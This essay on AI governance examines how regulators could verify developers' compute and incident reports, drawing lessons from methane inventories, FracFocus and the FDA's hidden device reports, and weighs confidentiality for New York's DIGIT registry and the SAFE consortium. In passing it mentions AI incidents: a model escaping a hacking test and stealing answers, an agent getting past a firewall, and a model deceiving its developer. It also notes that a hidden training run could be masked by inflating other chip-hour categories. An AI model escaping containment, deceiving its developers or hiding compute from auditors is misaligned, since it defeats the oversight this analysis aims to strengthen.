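Researchers outside government already use some of these traces. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images and construction permits, partly by looking at the cooling equipment. This works well for new sites built for AI, but less well when a data centre occupies a few floors of an older building.

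The traces mostly give an upper limit on training compute. Over a whole year, the 50,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations at the same 40 per cent. If the developer reported using 0.6 × 10^26 for training, the limit would be ten times the reported figure, but this would not show that the report was false, because the chips may have spent the rest of the year on inference, answering users' requests. As more computing goes to inference, the limit becomes less useful for checking reports of training compute.

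A registry could learn more from the same records by asking developers to account for all their chip-hours, divided into training, research, inference and idle time. A company that wanted to hide a training run would then have to inflate another category. If it overstated inference, the figure should look odd beside its sales and customer traffic. Auditors are used to this kind of reconciliation.

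Frequent readings of a site's electricity use can also help distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use can swing up and down every few seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes these swings because they can damage grid equipment. The paper's remedies smooth out the swings, so this way of identifying training may stop working.

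### When the supplier is the developer's partner

Cross-checking a compute report against another record assumes that the two come from different organisations. Google trains its models largely on chips it designs, in data centres it owns, so its chip allocation, internal cloud bill and compute report all come from the same company. If someone at Google misclassified a training run as research, all three records could repeat the mistake, so their agreement would not show that the report was correct.

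Partnerships also weaken the check, though less. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its main cloud suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and provide it with chips. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which buys its chips. None of these suppliers would gain much by falsifying a bill, and each would risk a fraud case. But they might interpret an ambiguous reporting rule the way an important customer they have invested in prefers. A supplier that owns part of a developer also shares the loss if regulators catch the developer misreporting.

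Other organisations still have independent records. Google doesn't make its own chips, so the manufacturer knows roughly how many it ordered. Grid operators and local authorities know how much power a site can draw. A state checking a company like Google would do best to start with those records, then ask for the raw logs from a few randomly chosen weeks and recalculate the total. The back-checks in Gujarat worked in much the same way.

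### Methane from oil and gas

The oil and gas industry shows how far a self-reported physical quantity can be from the truth even when nobody lies. Methane, the main component of natural gas, leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines, and it warms the climate far more per tonne than carbon dioxide. Since 2011 the larger American operators have had to report their emissions every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For most sources, they multiplied the number of valves, pumps or tanks by an emission factor, an average leak rate for that type of equipment, instead of measuring emissions. The EPA's national inventory relied on similar factors, many of them from a 1996 study that the agency published with the Gas Research Institute, an industry research body.

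An early measurement campaign, *Measurements of Methane Emissions at Natural Gas Production Sites in the United States* (David Allen and colleagues, 2013), seemed to support the official inventory. It covered 190 sites, and its national estimate was close to the inventory's. Nine gas companies and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, paid for it. The companies gave the researchers access to their sites, and companies willing to do that may well have leaked less than average. In 2015 Touché Howard, an engineer who had worked on the sampling technology, argued that a faulty sensor in the instrument had also missed large leaks. Allen's team rejected this.

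In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (2018), Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the EPA's figure. They combined measurements taken downwind of several hundred sites with aircraft measurements of whole regions. An instrument downwind of a site picks up everything that escapes, including leaks from equipment that nobody thought to test.

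*US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Evan Sherwin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed six regions that produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. Between 0.75 and 9.63 per cent of the gas produced was escaping, depending on the region and the date. The average was just under 3 per cent, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. The six regions were not a random sample, so the same ratio can't be assumed for the whole country. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of well sites caused more than half of well-site emissions.

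That concentration explains part of the gap. An open tank hatch or an unlit flare can release more than hundreds of normal sites, and an average based on a small sample will usually miss such events. The factors themselves were also too low. *Closing the Methane Gap in US Oil and Natural Gas Production Emissions Inventories* (Jeffrey Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the estimate for production sites from newer measurements of individual pieces of equipment. The result agreed with measurements of whole sites, and storage tanks and equipment leaks accounted for most of the difference from the official inventory. A company that followed the EPA's instructions exactly would therefore have reported too little, though some companies may also have been hiding leaks.

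Like an emission factor, the formula 6 × P × D can produce a wrong total even when everyone applies it honestly. Researchers devised it for the main training run, and it omits the compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If DIGIT adopted it as the official method, the registry's total would be too low, and the error would grow as reinforcement learning expands. No company would have much reason to point this out. DIGIT should therefore compare the formula's estimates with the chip logs of a few projects every year or so.

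The size of the methane gap is a poor guide to how large the errors in AI compute reports will be. Gas companies did not know how much they were leaking, but a developer's software records which chips ran each job, so a careful report should be accurate to within a few per cent. A careless or dishonest report would be harder to expose than one about methane, because scientists can measure leaks from the air without the gas field owner's permission but cannot measure a data centre's operations that way.

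The measurements changed the rules. In 2022 Congress ordered the EPA to base companies' reports on real data and created a charge on excess methane that would start at $900 a tonne. The EPA finished new reporting rules in May 2024, with updated factors and a new category for very large leaks, including those that outsiders detect from aircraft or satellites. The charge made it expensive to report more methane, much as a compute-based levy would make it expensive to report more compute, and the industry fought it. In 2025 Congress struck down the rule for collecting the charge, then postponed the charge to 2034. That September the EPA proposed suspending oil and gas reporting until 2034.

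A 2024 European regulation goes further, at least on paper. It requires oil and gas operators to measure methane emissions at each source, compare the sum with a separate measurement of the whole site, and explain any difference. This is the most useful idea from methane reporting for a compute registry, which could likewise require developers to reconcile the compute total calculated from their training formulas with the total calculated from their chip use.

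Someone also has to act on the difference. The United Nations Environment Programme runs a system that detects large methane plumes in satellite data and alerts the government and company responsible. In its first two years it sent about 1,200 alerts, and about 1 per cent received a substantive reply. A year later, the response rate had risen to about 12 per cent.

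## Who can read the registry

The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the gas industry's methane figures, so scientists could show that they were too low. Outsiders won't be able to check New York's incident reports in the same way, because the law keeps the reports confidential. Confidentiality may make the reports more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing the evidence they would need to judge whether DIGIT acts on them.

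| Reader | New York | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | DIGIT reads everything, with internal-use summaries limited to authorised staff | A neutral body, not yet named, would analyse confidential reports |
| Enforcement authority | The Attorney General, if DIGIT passes a report on | No stated right to read reports |
| Other government bodies | At DIGIT's discretion | "Non-controlling observers" |
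| Organisations harmed by an incident | No right to be told | Timely notice |
| Other companies | The yearly report, if DIGIT publishes it | Guidance drawn from members' reports |
| Researchers | No special access | None announced |
| Public | A list of large developers, and anonymised totals from 2028 | Members' preliminary reports and some recommendations |

### New York's rules

The RAISE Act places its tightest access limits on large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. DIGIT must take all reasonable precautions to keep these summaries from unauthorised staff. Developers file them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. These summaries could be the most informative documents in the registry. Narayan points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they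 release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and that most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of an unreleased research model.

Nobody can obtain an incident report through New York's freedom-of-information law, because the New York State Senate's text exempts the reports and any copies that DIGIT sends to other agencies. The exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421, but the duty to submit summaries of them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that this leaves the summaries open to requests, though a court would probably treat the reference as a drafting error.

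Disclosure statements have no special exemption. If DIGIT began asking for training compute in them, a developer that wanted to keep its figure secret would have to rely on the state's general rule for business records. That rule protects trade secrets and information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Some compute figures would probably qualify, but the developer would have to justify the exemption.

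DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The act lists factors to weigh, including the severity of the incident and any continuing danger, but leaves the decision to DIGIT. The act doesn't limit sharing to bodies in New York, so DIGIT could apparently warn a foreign government about an incident like the Medicare breach. But New York can't control what happens to a copy in California or Washington, where other records laws apply. DIGIT should agree on confidentiality with each recipient before sharing anything.

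From January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. WRFA calls this a public report, but the act only requires DIGIT to send it to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees. A report with so many political readers will probably become public, and DIGIT could settle the matter by promising to publish it. The report will cover only incidents that DIGIT has reviewed. Since DIGIT can choose not to review reports from the public, an outsider's report might not even be counted in the total.

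California must produce a similar report from January 2027, a year before New York. Its first edition should show how much an anonymised report about so few companies can reveal.

New York's arrangement does little to help companies learn from each other. A developer whose safeguard has failed cannot find out from DIGIT whether a rival's safeguard failed in the same way, unless the yearly report describes the problem or DIGIT decides to publish a warning. Independent researchers have no right of access either. The centre at Binghamton belongs to a state university, so it may count as a government body, and DIGIT could then share reports with it.

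### What SAFE would share

SAFE, by contrast, is meant to spread lessons among companies. The Linux Foundation wrote that SAFE could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks, recommended software settings and guidance on responding to incidents. These would help a security team more than New York's yearly totals would. The foundation did not say in its announcement whether members could read one another's reports or would receive only the analysis.

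The draft leaves publication partly to the judgement of SAFE and its members, subject to safety considerations. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised SAFE's governance in CircleID, asked whose safety that meant, since a company may find it convenient to treat embarrassment as a security risk. He proposed that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, documented, reviewable exceptions that expire. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not have the final say.

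Accascina took this rule from aviation. Anyone can search NASA's database of anonymised pilots' reports, and NASA publishes lessons from them in a bulletin called CALLBACK. He also argued that members have a selfish reason to publish. People outside the membership can build AI wherever they have weights and computing power, and a mistake they keep making may eventually harm the members too.

### Why anonymity is hard with few reporters

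NASA can make a pilot anonymous by removing the pilot's name because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but this works much less well for AI companies because there are only a few. If a report described a model that escaped from a hacking test and stole the answers from a company that hosts AI models, every reader who had followed the news in July 2026 would recognise OpenAI. DIGIT could remove enough detail to hide the company's identity, but the report would then probably be useless to an engineer.

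Published totals can also reveal individual companies' figures. Suppose three developers report 60, 30 and 10 incidents, and DIGIT publishes only the total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 30 and learn that the other two reported 70 between them. The largest therefore reported at most 70, only 17 per cent above the true figure of 60.

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish sales figures for an industry with a few big firms. Many of them use the p-per-cent rule. A total T is unsafe to publish if

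T − x1 − x2 < (p / 100) × x1

where x1 is the largest contribution and x2 the second largest. What remains after subtracting both is the amount by which the second firm's best guess overshoots the largest firm's true figure. If that is too small, the guess is too good. In the example the remainder is 10, which is 17 per cent of 60. The total therefore fails the rule when p is 20, though it would pass if p were 10. The rule tests the second-largest firm because it can usually make the best guess. The third firm can subtract only its own 10, so it would put the limit at 90.

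The next table changes only the largest firm's figure.

| Largest firm | Second | Third | Total | Remainder as a share of the largest | Safe to publish at p = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 25% | Yes |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 20% | Just |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 17% | No |
| 120 | 30 | 10 | 160 | 8% | No |

A dominant firm can thus make the total unpublishable without asking anyone for secrecy. It may even gain secrecy by becoming less safe, since a rise from 50 incidents to 120 makes a publishable total clearly unsafe to publish. This isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the firm has done nothing to obtain the result. But the public loses the figure in the year when it would be most worrying. A total of training compute would have the same weakness if one company trained far larger models than the rest.

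The usual remedies work badly here. Combining three similar years gives 180, 90 and a remainder of 30, which is still 17 per cent of the largest figure. Hiding a single category fails if DIGIT also publishes the total, because readers can subtract to find the missing number. A broad range, such as 50 to 150 incidents, would protect the firms but could conceal a doubling. Some statistical agencies ask the dominant firm for permission to publish, but in a safety registry this would give the largest developer a veto.

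DIGIT doesn't have to adopt the p-per-cent rule. The act requires anonymised and aggregated information but sets no test for either. Statisticians designed the rule to protect commercial figures such as sales, and there is much less reason to protect a count of serious safety incidents. A competitor that learned a rival had about 60 incidents could use the number in advertising but would learn no technical secret. The simplest solution is for DIGIT to announce, before any reports arrive, that it will always publish the total.

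DIGIT could also get around anonymity by using section 1429, which lets it consider additional publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It could try to make each developer publish its own account once the immediate danger has passed, much as SAFE's members would. A developer might argue in court that this defeats the confidentiality of its original report, so clearer wording from the legislature would help.

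### FracFocus

The closest precedent for a public registry with industry funding is FracFocus, which records the chemicals American companies use in fracking for oil and gas. The Ground Water Protection Council, an association of state water regulators, launched the registry in April 2011 and ran it with the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, which represents oil-producing states. Early funding came from the US Department of Energy and from industry trade associations, including the American Petroleum Institute, so the companies that reported to the registry helped fund it.

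Reporting to FracFocus was voluntary at first. Bloomberg News found in 2012 that companies had left out more than two in five of the wells they fracked in eight states during the registry's first months. States then began to require reports, and by 2013 eleven of them directed or allowed companies to use FracFocus to comply with the law.

FracFocus was public but hard to use. It published a separate PDF for each well, and readers had to find the wells one at a time. They couldn't search the whole collection for a chemical or download it as a table. SkyTruth, a small environmental group, wrote software to extract the data from thousands of the PDFs and published the result. Colorado's regulators ruled that companies would have to report to the state instead if the registry could not be searched by chemical by January 2013. The operators added better search tools shortly before that deadline.

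Companies could withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret. The published estimates of how often they did so cover different periods and count different things:

| Who counted | Reports covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | January 2011 to February 2013 | 11% of ingredient entries withheld, and at least one on over 70% of forms |
| An advisory board to the US energy secretary | From June 2013 | At least one chemical withheld at about 84% of wells |
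| Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu | March 2011 to April 2015 | 16.5% of ingredient entries withheld |

The first and third rows use similar measures, so withholding probably rose as reporting became compulsory. This is plausible because a company that dislikes disclosure can ignore a voluntary registry, but under a compulsory one its easiest option is to claim a trade secret.

In April 2013 Konschnik, then at Harvard Law School, published *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* with Margaret Holden and Alexa Shasteen. They concluded that FracFocus failed as a tool for enforcing state law. It didn't tell states when a company filed a form, so officials could not easily see whether it was late. It did little to catch missing or invalid chemical identifiers. It also let companies decide what was a trade secret, even where state law set conditions, and their claims were inconsistent.

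FracFocus's operators replied that the study misrepresented what the system could do and how it fitted into state regulation. They had a point, because FracFocus was never a regulator and the states kept their powers to inspect and fine. But a state that told companies to report to FracFocus and then did not check the forms had in practice handed FracFocus much of the regulator's job.

Later reforms fixed many of the technical faults. New versions checked entries more carefully, and from 2015 anyone could download the data in bulk. Volunteers at the Open-FF project now clean the data and flag errors, which they could not do if the registry were confidential. California went further in limiting secrecy, with a 2013 law that stopped companies from treating the identities of fracking chemicals as trade secrets.

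One reform reduced secrecy without a ban on withholding information. Companies often wanted to hide the recipe of a particular product, so the advisory board recommended that they list all the chemicals in a well together, without linking each one to a product. In *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting* (2016), Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies using this format withheld about a quarter as much. More open companies may have been quicker to adopt the format, so it may not explain the whole difference. DIGIT could similarly publish one list of the developers that reported incidents and another of the safeguards that failed, without connecting them. With only three developers, some readers would still guess the connections, but engineers would get the information they needed about which safeguards failed.

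The industry was right that disclosure had a commercial cost. *Learning by Viewing?* (2018), by Robert Fetter, Andrew Steck and two colleagues, examined Pennsylvania, where the researchers could see companies' chemical choices before rivals could. After disclosure, companies copied one another's mixtures, and some copiers' wells became more productive. The most productive companies then experimented less, presumably because rivals could copy whatever worked.

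Disclosure also had a benefit. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon found that concentrations of fracking-related salts in rivers and streams fell by 9 to 14 per cent after states required disclosure. Companies spilled less and used fewer hazardous chemicals, and the researchers traced part of the effect to pressure from local groups and the press. The exact figure is uncertain because states often tightened other rules at around the same time. Still, a public registry seems to have changed what companies did, despite many trade-secret gaps. AI incidents don't affect neighbours in the way a polluted stream does, but AI developers also face pressure from customers and journalists.

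### The FDA's closed reports

A public registry can also mislead people if some reports go elsewhere. The FDA publishes reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers instead send periodic summaries of well-known problems to an internal database. Companies had to apply for this exemption and still had to report deaths individually.

The agency had a sensible reason for accepting summaries, since thousands of near-identical reports about a familiar fault take time to process and summaries left its staff freer to look for new faults. But few doctors knew the programme existed. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million reports to the internal database since 2016. For surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, MAUDE listed 84 malfunctions in 2016, while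 the internal database had nearly 10,000. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, had searched MAUDE after a stapler jammed during an operation and found far fewer cases than his colleagues' experience led him to expect.

The agency ended the programme within months and published about 5.7 million old reports. It also tightened its rules on staplers. It now has a different scheme for summarising malfunctions, but those summaries appear in MAUDE.

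The manufacturers had broken no rule, and the agency had the data all along. The harm came from a public count that looked complete. New York's act allows a mild version of this, because a large developer can ask DIGIT for its own schedule for submitting internal-use summaries. A developer might have sound reasons for an unusual schedule, but DIGIT should publish a list of such agreements, and each yearly report should state which kinds of incident it leaves out.

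### How much secrecy is worth keeping

The best argument for secrecy comes from INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator. Its inspectors can be blunt because the public never sees a plant's grade, though rival executives and the insurer do. SAFE so far has no insurer or regulator whose decisions would depend on its findings, so keeping them secret would remove public pressure without replacing it.

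The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations voluntarily gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on events at power plants, on condition that they stayed confidential. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the federal Freedom of Information Act. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the Commission could withhold them. The court reasoned that the government would receive less voluntary information if it could not keep such information secret, and allowed stronger protection for voluntary reports than for compulsory ones.

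SAFE's members can stop reporting if their reports leak, so SAFE has a good case for keeping them confidential. New York requires developers to report regardless of what DIGIT publishes, but they could respond to publicity by writing less, as the state's form allows, or by reading the definition of an incident more narrowly. These risks justify delaying and editing the reports, but not keeping them secret permanently. Banks submitted low rates for LIBOR partly because everyone could see them the same day, which is another reason for delay.

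Organisations may ignore a confidential registry and still report to a public one. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railways, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. In March 2009 the FAA proposed closing its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife to the public, fearing that airlines and airports would otherwise stop reporting. After protests, the government opened the database the next month, and the number of reports rose. A later estimate was that 91 per cent of collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the agency. A bird strike had just forced an airliner to land on the Hudson River, which surely encouraged reporting, and a bird strike is less embarrassing to report than losing control of an AI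 model.

Some details should stay secret for longer. A report may explain a security flaw that others have not yet fixed, or include a customer's private conversations with a model. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns, which pseudonyms and aggregation may not fully remove. These risks justify editing a report, but they are poor reasons to hide that an incident happened or which company's model was involved.

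Approved researchers could have more access than the public. The US Census Bureau has long let outside researchers use confidential business records in secure rooms, where staff check every result before it leaves. Researchers with similar access to DIGIT's reports could compare developers and test whether the office treats large ones more leniently, without publishing anyone's technical details. Developers should not choose or employ these researchers.

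### When rivals share data

Competitors that exchange information can break competition law even if they never agree on a price. American courts look at what information the companies share and what it allows them to do. Meat processors, for example, sent detailed figures on output and costs to the company Agri Stats, which returned them as anonymised comparisons. The US Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023, alleging that processors could tell which figures belonged to which rival and used the reports to keep prices high.

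Sharing an account of how an agent got past a firewall carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause competition problems. A 2015 federal law added an explicit exemption, which lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. The exemption covers technical information about cyber threats, so it may not cover a report about a model that deceived its own developer.

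The risk to competition grows when reports reveal unreleased models, launch dates or computing plans. If three developers could see how much compute each rival planned to use next year, they could all train more slowly without discussing it. An agreement to delay releases until everyone had fixed a flaw might be good for safety, but it would also restrict competition, and the companies would want legal advice or a government's approval first. A public office that collects compute figures and doesn't pass them on avoids most of this risk.

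Until 2023, federal guidance generally considered an exchange safe if a third party managed the data, the data were at least three months old, and each published figure came from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance because it thought these tests were too permissive for modern data analysis. The three developers in the earlier example would have failed them because there are only three and one supplied 60 per cent of the incidents. SAFE could reduce the risk by keeping commercial plans out of its forms and letting only the operator's staff read the originals.

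Members of an exchange may also gain an unfair advantage. The alliance behind SAFE includes Capital One and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE. If SAFE found a flaw in a widely used AI agent and warned only its members, Capital One could protect itself while a small bank outside the alliance remained exposed. Security companies such as CrowdStrike could also start selling a defence before their competitors knew customers needed one.

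Researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, serious flaws in computer processors, in mid-2017. A few large technology companies had months to prepare, but many smaller cloud companies and the US government learned of the flaws only when the news broke in January 2018. Keeping the group small made sense because an early announcement would have helped attackers, but the companies in the group also decided who else could join.

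Competition law limits how far members can exploit such a position. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, whose rules let members make it harder for local competitors to join and barred members from passing its news to outsiders. SAFE would face less legal risk and be more useful if any qualified organisation could join on the same terms and if urgent warnings went to members and non-members at the same time.
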